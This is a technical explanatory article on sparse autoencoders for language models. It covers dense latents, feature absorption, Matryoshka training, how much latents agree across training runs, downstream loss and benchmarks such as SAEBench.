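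OpenAI's idea that one latent cancels the other would require both to be active on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most of the frequently active latents never activate on the same token as their opposites, so cancellation can't be the usual explanation. It also reports that autoencoders with different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

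We would expect this if sparsity normally determines the directions of latents. If two perpendicular features rarely occur together, latents aligned with them can reconstruct most tokens where either occurs with one active latent, while latents rotated by 45 degrees need two, so the sparsity constraint favors the aligned latents. If both features are present on almost every token, either set needs two active latents and reconstructs equally well. Little in training then favors the true directions, so a dense latent may be an arbitrary mixture of several real properties.

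### What the dense latents in Gemma track

Sun and colleagues then tried to explain the dense latents in Gemma Scope's dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, using one dictionary for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They defined six classes and a test for each:

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text | sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the text throughout |
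| Context-binding | over 75% of the changes that steering causes go the intended way | middle layers |
| Nullspace | over 0.2 of the reading direction lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on predictions | 40% of dense latents in the last layer |
| Alphabet | at least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes or most suppresses start with the same character | 20% of dense latents in the last layer |
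| Meaningful word | predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | mainly early layers |
| Principal component | cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first component | one pair in most layers |

The position latents are the easiest to understand. A model needs information about its position in a sentence to predict when the sentence will end, so this information is useful on every token. Inserting extra line breaks into a text did not affect the paragraph latents, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

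The alphabet latents relate to the first letter of the next token. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Only 21 of the last layer's 114 alphabet latents are dense. Others are more specific, such as one for tokens starting with "br", which is active on 0.6% of tokens.

Nullspace latents write in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. They can still affect how confident the model is, because it rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before predicting. Suppose the part of the stream that affects the prediction has length 3 and the nullspace part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling, the first part has only three fifths of the fixed length. Without the nullspace part, it would have the full length, and the prediction would be more confident. When Sun and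 colleagues removed the direction of one pair of nullspace latents, the model did become more confident, and the effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed. But removing some other nullspace latents had hardly any effect.

The context-binding latents are the most surprising, because their meaning seems to change from one text to another. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered the model by pushing its activations towards either latent while it continued a text, then asked a second language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, over three quarters of the changes in the second model's answer were in the intended direction, whereas about half would be expected if steering had no effect.

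The judge labeled 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This may be because the direction works like a register that holds whatever topic is current, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that it represents one fixed property too abstract to describe.

These six classes account for less than half of the dense latents. The tests are also fairly lenient. A latent can pass the position test with a rank correlation of 0.4, which accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks, so it could mostly be tracking something else. The team thinks some of the unexplained latents are noisy combinations of sparse features. They examined only one model and one dictionary per layer in this detail.

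### Penalizing dense latents

Google DeepMind's researchers initially treated dense latents as a defect. When they introduced JumpReLU, they found that JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders tend to have more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders do, and that these latents tend to be less interpretable. In a discussion of those results, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one researcher guessed that returning to an L1 penalty would remove the dense latents. The team had not checked this, and an L1 penalty had given them worse reconstructions for a given L0.

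In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed JumpReLU's sparsity penalty to discourage frequent activation. The usual penalty counts active latents, so one latent active on 40% of tokens adds as much to it as four latents active on 10% each. A penalty that grows faster than frequency is higher for the single latent. If it were the square of the frequency, for instance, it would be 0.16 for the single latent and 0.04 for the four together, so training would tend to split the dense latent. The change makes reconstruction worse, because a single latent may have been the most efficient way to represent a property that is nearly always present.

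A commenter on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that the frequent latents might be directions in a dense subspace that the model uses. If so, splitting them could produce latents that score better for interpretability but match the model less well. For example, a latent for late positions might be split into one for the ends of recipes and another for the ends of contracts. These would be easy to name, but they wouldn't show that the model tracks position in the same way in every text.

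The retraining test supports this objection, since the dense latents depended on particular directions in the activations. The penalty shows that a dictionary can work without dense latents, but not that the model has no dense features. The penalty may still improve latents that are only noisy mixtures of sparse features, but nobody has a reliable way to distinguish these from latents that represent real dense features.

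### A few very large activations

A special case of density comes from massive activations, the outliers on a few tokens that can put most of the variance along the first principal component. Delisle and Tan show how this affects the usual error figures. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along that component, the reported error is

$$E_{\text{total}} = w_1 E_{\text{along}} + (1 - w_1)\, E_{\text{outside}}$$

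where $E_{\text{along}}$ and $E_{\text{outside}}$ are the normalised errors along the component and in all other directions. Autoencoders reconstruct the component almost perfectly, so the total is close to $(1 - w_1)\,E_{\text{outside}}$. They measured the following for TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents:

| Subject model | Variance along the first component | Reported error | Error outside the component |
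|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.21 |

The autoencoder for Qwen looks more than a hundred times better than the one for Gemma by reported error, but it is worse outside the first component. This should affect OpenAI's figures much less, because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length. For their released GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the first component was only 3% higher than the total error with this scaling, but about 11 times higher without it. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically about twice the total.

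Massive activations also affect which latents look important. An autoencoder can reconstruct the dominant component with one latent that points along it or with several that point partly sideways. If an activation has length 100 along the component, one aligned latent with a value of 100 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents at 60 degrees to the component, on opposite sides, also reconstruct it exactly if each has a value of 100. Each contributes 50 along the component and 87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. TopK does not penalize large values, so it does not favor the single latent.

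In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 38 and 106 latents shared the component in this way. Removing one of them can seriously damage the model's predictions, because the sideways parts of the others no longer cancel. These latents therefore rank among the most important in the dictionary, even though a new training run produces different ones. In GPT-2 small, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

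Not all of these latents are dense. In GPT-2, they make up 63 of the 64 active latents on the 1.4% of tokens with massive activations, but only about 3 on ordinary tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 27 of them are active even on ordinary tokens. That dictionary has roughly a hundred of them, so the average one is active on about a quarter of all tokens.

The property here is real, but the trained autoencoder represents it badly. Delisle and Tan mainly address this by removing the first component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This lowered the error outside the component by 34% for Qwen and by 1% to 5% for the other models. In the models with the ranking problem, 4% to 40% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run before the change, and 73% to almost 100% did after it. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK also made the top latents much more consistent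 on GPT-2 small, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

### Can an explanation leave dense latents out?

A few dense latents can account for a large share of the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues estimate a latent's importance by its average squared value over all tokens, including those where it is zero. By this measure, one latent active on 40% of tokens is as important as 4,000 latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 and equally strong when active.

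The share of active latents that are dense varies a lot between models and layers. In GPT-2 small, an average token activates 1.25 of the four recurring latents, or about 4% of all its active latents when *k* is 32. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21 alphabet latents make up a fifth of the dense latents, so there are roughly a hundred in all. Since each is active on over 10% of tokens, together they must account for at least ten active latents on an average token.

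The share of variance that dense latents account for also depends on which tokens a researcher counts. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the first principal component holds about 77% of the variance if special tokens such as the start marker are included, but only about 15% if they are excluded. A pair of dense latents that reconstructs this component could therefore account for most of the variance with special tokens included, but only a modest part without them.

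Setting dense latents to zero is a poor way to leave them out, because the model may depend on their usual values. Delisle and Tan tested this dependence for the first principal component by replacing its value with an average. In GPT-2 small, the overall average raised the prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73, but the average for each token's position left it almost unchanged. An explanation of a GPT-2 small prediction can therefore treat this component as a background value that depends only on position. In Qwen2.5 7B, the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so the component can't be treated this way.

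Other dense latents matter for particular predictions. Explaining why a model chose one word over another may require the alphabet latents, and explaining its confidence may require the nullspace latents. It is safer to read an opposite pair as one signed quantity, and to compare whole dense subspaces between dictionaries instead of individual latents. Researchers can still report the combined contribution of unexplained dense latents next to the reconstruction error, to show how much of the activation the named latents leave out.

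## Do larger sparse autoencoders find more of a model's concepts?

Reconstruction error averages over everything in the activations, so it doesn't show which concepts have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet clearly has and searched for a latent for each in their three sparse autoencoders for the model. Larger autoencoders had latents for more of the concepts, but even the largest, with 34 million latents, had none for many of them.

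### How Anthropic matched concepts to latents

For each concept, the search went as follows:

1. Give Sonnet a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and find the five latents with the highest values on its last token.
2. Have Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five responds to.
3. Ask a person whether any explanation names the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

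The last step was fairly strict. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, while one about such physicists and "especially" Feynman just barely did. The search may also have missed some matches, because it would overlook a latent for the concept if that latent ranked sixth on the phrase.

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in the largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Combinations of broader latents may still represent the others in the reconstruction, as in the Danish footballer example in the first section.

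### How common a concept has to be

Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it came up in the training text. To measure this, the team took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name appeared. (The count was imperfect for words like "lead", which is an element and also a verb.)

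In every category, common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar across categories and slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million alive latents, so this frequency was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

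| Dictionary | Alive latents | A concept has an even chance of its own latent at about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents | 1.0 million | one mention per million tokens |
| 4 million latents | 2.7 million | one mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million latents | 12 million | one mention per 12 million tokens |
| Hypothetical | 1 billion | one mention per billion tokens |

When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. This makes extrapolating to the last row more reasonable, although its billion alive latents are more than 80 times the number in the largest dictionary they tested.

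Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law. If concepts follow that law and a dictionary learns them in order of frequency, as in the simplest version of the model by Michaud and colleagues, the *n*th concept it learns would have a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. This would explain why the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of alive latents, but not why the constant of proportionality is so close to one.

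The rule is based on concrete nouns, and nobody has tested it on abstract concepts such as sarcasm, which can't be counted with a word search. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoder's training data or in Sonnet's, because the two were very similar and a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the autoencoder's data is what matters, a developer could find rare medical concepts, for example, by training an autoencoder on medical text.

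### The cost of a full set

The frequency rule also suggests that a larger dictionary needs more training text. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn a latent for it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to *n*.

A dictionary with a billion latents for one layer would then need 2.4 trillion training tokens and nearly 200 times the compute used to train GPT-3, up from the earlier estimate of about 45 times, which was based on OpenAI's fit.

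Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They expected that finding a full set for every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet, and concluded that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. One option they mention is to reduce the compute autoencoders need with a mixture of experts, an approach later tried in the Switch autoencoder. Another is to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using the subject model's gradients.

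### New concepts and finer divisions of old ones

Only some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent concepts that the smaller one lacked. In Anthropic's dictionary with 1 million latents, one latent responded to San Francisco. The dictionary with 4 million had two more specific latents in its place, and the one with 34 million had eleven, all with writing directions close to the original's. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, with writing directions in the same region, that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

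In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tell the two cases apart with a method they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure whether the reconstruction improves. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1. If the smaller dictionary has no latent for it, adding one reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. But if the smaller dictionary already represents it, the reconstruction now contains the feature twice, and the error rises from 0 to 1.

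Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they looked for a shortcut. On GPT-2 small, latents usually improved the reconstruction if their writing direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary, and usually made it worse otherwise. They therefore classed a latent as new if it fell below this threshold. (For Gemma 2 2B the best threshold was 0.4.)

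Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with a dictionary of 768 latents. One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The remaining 879 latents overlapped with the 768 in the smaller dictionary. Random variation between training runs can't explain most of the new latents, because 94% of latents had a match between dictionaries of the same width.

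The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of that improvement. To get the rest, Leask and colleagues had to replace groups of old latents with their counterparts from the larger dictionary. These replacements also reduced the average number of active latents, so the finer latents describe much of the same content more sparsely.

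### When latents combine concepts

Some of the counterparts resembled several old latents, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a latent for blue.

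To find such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the writing directions of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small. About four of the second autoencoder's latents were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the explanations of the parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

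The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary, which suggests that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of latents from narrow ones. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the writing directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component specific to Einstein that the list of parts leaves out.

### How specific latents absorb general ones

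Splitting can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent for tokens starting with "l" had split into one for lower case and one for upper case, and a researcher can easily use both. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome variant, in which the general latent remains but stops activating in certain cases because a more specific latent activates in its place.

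Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). The activation on "sun" is then (1, 0), leaving aside everything else about the word. On "short" it is (1, 1), because "short" also starts with S. A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Writing direction of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
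| Writing direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "sun" | S latent | S latent |
| Active on "short" | both | "short" latent only |
| L1 penalty on "short", before weighting | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption is sparser by either measure, so training favors it, and the encoder can easily produce it. If the S latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), its value is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The latent then seems to mean "starts with S" but actually means "starts with S, except for 'short'".

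Chanin and colleagues found this case in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The main latent for S activated on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The writing direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the model's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other S tokens, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

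The language model also relied on this contribution when it spelled the word. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing the latent had no significant effect if the team had already taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The measure starts from tokens whose first letter a simple classifier can read from the activation, but on which the first-letter latents are inactive. It counts the tokens where a single other latent supplies most of the first-letter information. This count probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where several latents supply that information together or where the first-letter latent is active but too weak. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved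 the letter's information to another token.

Absorption happened more often in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Width matters because a narrow dictionary has no latent for the word "short" that could absorb anything. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily" or "Sue", because those names had their own latents.

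This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent for deception could activate correctly on every example a researcher checks and still fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own latent. Researchers can't discover this by reading only the texts that activate the latent, because the examples it misses are not among them.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

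Absorption is possible because the general latent and the specific one always work together, so either can do the other's job. Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, prevent this by making the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activation by itself. The loss is a sum over several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

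Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only. In the main experiment of Bussmann and colleagues, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. (The full loss also has OpenAI's extra term against dead latents.)

In the example with "short", suppose the S latent is in the smallest nested dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the S latent is active, the error is 1. The larger dictionary can reach an error of zero either way, so the total loss is lower when the S latent stays active. The first latents therefore learn general concepts, while later ones add detail. Nesting does not help if both latents are in the smallest dictionary, because every nested reconstruction then includes both.

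Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct slightly less accurately than the non-nested design, leaving 30% of the variance unexplained instead of 28%. With more active latents, the downstream loss was about the same for both designs. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. When the width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most scores for the Matryoshka design improved or stayed level, while those for other designs often fell.

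These results show that much of the harm from greater width is due to the training loss rather than width itself. But the evidence on absorption comes mostly from first letters, where the general category and its members are unusually clear. The largest dictionary in the comparison also has less than 1% as many latents as Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest.

### Do the same latents appear in every training run?

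If an autoencoder found a model's true features, retraining it with a different random seed should give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one autoencoder to a latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

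On one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Seven more dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer brought the total there to nine, and on average about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine contained over 100,000 latents that appeared in only one dictionary, about three times the number in a single dictionary.

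Many of the latents that appeared only once had explanations that scored well, although the average score was lower than for shared latents. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses many interpretable latents that another run would have found.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues found the 94% agreement mentioned above. Both studies used GPT-2 small. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the narrower dictionaries in those studies and to the activation function. In their tests, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Agreement also rose with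 longer training and fell with wider dictionaries or more active latents.

If the trend with width continues, two dictionaries with millions of latents each would share less than a third of their latents, but nobody has published a comparison of two runs at that size.

A later study suggests that the disagreement between runs matters less than these figures imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run, across several models, widths and designs. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also lay mostly in subspaces that recurred between runs. Other researchers found something similar for dense latents,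 where different runs recover the same subspace but divide it into latents differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found a partial remedy by pooling the distinct latents from several runs into new dictionaries. These were more stable and explained as much variance as before, but a developer has to pay for several training runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested losses don't guarantee the same latents across runs or levels of sparsity, so Matryoshka training is not a substitute for pooling. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave alike without reproducing the same latents, so a good score doesn't guarantee matching latents either.

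### Is there a right width?

If a model has a fixed list of features, a sparse autoencoder should have one latent for each. With fewer latents, it leaves features out, and with more, it has to split or combine them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's uniqueness theorem supports this view for activations that are exactly linear and sparse, and so does the stability they found across widths.

Leask and colleagues argue that no single dictionary width is right. Their stitching experiments show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and their breakdown of latents like the one for Einstein shows that wide dictionaries contain combinations. None of the widths they tried produced a dictionary that was both complete and free of combinations. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two small models, with dictionaries of at most 98,304 latents.

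Splitting and disagreement between runs do not prove that a model has no fixed list of features. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data with four known features by letting one appear only when another was present. The autoencoder had the right number of latents, but the sparsity penalty still led it to learn latents that did not match the features. Agreement between runs would not prove that a fixed list exists either, because a penalty can cause every run to make the same error.

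The case for several levels of detail is stronger in practice. A model that can discuss both San Francisco and Alcatraz plausibly uses both concepts, and a researcher may need either one. Under the frequency rule, a dictionary needs at least about 5 million alive latents to have an even chance of containing a latent for a specific concept that appears once in 5 million tokens, and more if some latents represent curved features. The general concept is easier to find in a narrow dictionary or in the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary. A researcher should check either latent against labelled examples before relying on it, to find cases where it fails to activate.

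Researchers can also arrange a trained dictionary's latents into levels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, grouped 36,864 latents by the similarity of their written explanations, so that a user can go from a broad cluster such as punctuation down to a single latent for dashes. This makes a large dictionary easier to explore, but it doesn't change the latents or fill any gaps caused by absorption.

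## Does lower reconstruction error make an autoencoder more faithful and useful?

An autoencoder can reconstruct most of an activation and still lose information that the language model needs for its next prediction. Downstream loss measures this directly. It is the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

### What GPT-4 loses

Gao and colleagues measured the downstream loss of their 16-million-latent autoencoder by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the scale that most earlier papers used.

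That scale compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very large and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose GPT-4's loss is 2 normally and 12 with a zeroed stream. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with 10, but it equals the difference in loss between GPT-4 and a model trained with a tenth of its compute. If each further tenfold cut in compute added another 0.18, a model trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would still score about 95%.

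The compute figure is therefore more informative, but because it is an average over all tokens, it can't show whether the reconstruction makes every prediction slightly worse or a few kinds of prediction much worse.

Lower error makes an autoencoder more faithful within a single design. When Gao and colleagues changed only the width, the increase in downstream loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. The relation is looser between designs. On GPT-2 small, TopK autoencoders had a lower downstream loss than other types with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders trained end-to-end to preserve the model's predictions generally reconstruct activations badly but change the predictions little.

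The remaining error harms the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues inserted the linear and nonlinear parts of the error into the model separately and found that each raised the loss in proportion to its size. In some layers, the nonlinear part hardly shrank as the autoencoder got wider.

### Are the errors worse than random noise?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either its autoencoder reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. This suggested that autoencoders systematically lose the information that matters most to the model.

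Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's noise was equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the model is less sensitive to changes along directions where they vary little. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the length of the error. Most of the gap disappeared with this more realistic noise, though the result varied between layers.

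Reconstruction errors are therefore not unusually damaging for their size. But they do as much damage as mixing in pieces of unrelated activations, which is still a real loss of information.

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the writing directions of latents that were inactive in the text. This changed the model's predictions more than noise in arbitrary directions did. It changed them more than the realistic noise only for some combinations of autoencoder type and L0, and latents from sparser autoencoders had larger effects. These results are only weak evidence that the latents match directions with a special role in the model.

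### Do larger dictionaries have better latents?

Faithful reconstruction is of little use to a researcher who cannot understand the latents. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the latents themselves in several ways, mostly on GPT-2 small:

- **Known features.** They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result.
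- **Simple explanations.** A program looked at up to 16 activations of a latent and built short token patterns, with wildcards, that predict when it activates. The team then tested the patterns on other text.
- **Sparse effects.** They removed one latent at a time and recorded how the model's score for every possible token changed, over 16 positions in the text.
- **Prediction from explanations.** They replaced the latents' real values with the values that the token patterns predicted, and measured the downstream loss.

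To measure the sparsity of effects, they added up the absolute changes in the scores, squared the total, and divided it by the sum of the squared changes. If removing a latent changes three scores by 1 and leaves the rest alone, this gives 9/3 = 3, the number of scores affected. As a share of all the scores, the result was 10% to 14% for latents and about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

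| Measure | Wider dictionary | More active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Known features | better | better at first, then worse |
| Simple explanations | better | worse |
| Sparse effects | better | better, but worse at *k* = 512 |
| Prediction from explanations | better | worse |

Wider autoencoders generally did better on every measure, but no single value of *k* was best for all of them. The classification tasks depend on the researchers' guesses about which features a model should have, and the token patterns cannot capture abstract features.

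An explanation of a latent can also score well while being too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to an explanation that predicted activation on every "stop", because it mostly rewarded covering the real activations and did little to penalize false alarms. The problem is worse in wide dictionaries, where latents are more specific.

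The team's token patterns varied greatly in how well they predicted a latent's activations. For one latent, 97% of the predicted activations were real, and the patterns found 56% of all its activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet clearly correspond to a single concept. They thought better methods, more latents and more training tokens might fix this.

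### What does the Golden Gate Bridge latent respond to?

Anthropic's best-known latent for Claude 3 Sonnet, named for the Golden Gate Bridge, has a similar problem. When Templeton and colleagues raised its value far above normal, the model became preoccupied with the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post published soon after the paper, objects that the name fits only the latent's strongest activations. The post estimates from Anthropic's chart that these are less than 10% of the total. In the median case, Anthropic's automated rating was that the text was irrelevant to the bridge.

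How much this matters depends on the use. Someone steering a model can set a latent to a very high value, where its meaning is clear. A detector for code errors needs the latent to be reliable at every activation strength, because a low threshold would flag correct code and a high one would miss real errors.

A commenter replied that strong activations deserve more weight, because removing weak ones affects the model's predictions less. If the strongest tenth of a latent's activations are on average 20 times as strong as the rest, they account for 2/2.9, or 69%, of its total activation. But weak activations still have some effect, so a researcher who does not explain them does not fully know what the latent contributes.

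The post also compared Anthropic's published lists of safety-relevant latents. For only 7 of the 22 latents listed for the dictionary with 1 million latents, the author found a related one on the largest dictionary's list. "Political revolution" and "phishing attacks" were among the unmatched latents. But the lists were probably not exhaustive, and another commenter was 80% confident that searching the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing ones.

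### Recovery of known features

Artificial data allows a more direct test because researchers know the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* so that activations are exact sums of linear features, so curved features or other violations of the method's assumptions cannot explain a poor result. Even so, no design recovered the features perfectly, and matching pursuit, the design with the lowest error, had poor latents.

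A further experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggests why. They packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so the features' directions overlapped more. The other designs then reconstructed the activations less well, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more of the variance even though its latents matched the true features less closely. It chooses each latent to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, so it can use chance overlaps between directions to lower the error.

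Correlated features have a similar effect on autoencoders in general. When features occurred together more often, the autoencoders explained more variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. A latent that combines two features is efficient if they usually appear together.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a larger gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on different artificial data. Three of the four designs in the paper explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The recovery rate depends on the data and on what counts as a match, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

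The error can also stop falling before the latents have settled. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The error levelled off within 20 passes over the data, but dictionaries from different random starting points kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000 passes. Developers who stop training when the error levels off may therefore stop too early.

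### SAEBench, and whether its scores can be trusted

For real language models, researchers mostly rely on *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests that evaluate latents as well as reconstruction. According to Delisle and Tan's summary of its results, a better trade-off between sparsity and error did not reliably improve concept detection, the separation of concepts or automated interpretation. They also cite Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that rescaling activations to equal variance in every direction improved the latents' ability to detect concepts but worsened reconstruction.

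Besides sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few latents, SAEBench includes tests that intervene on the latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents that matter most for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.
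- **RAVEL** tries to change one fact about an entity in the model's output without changing related ones.

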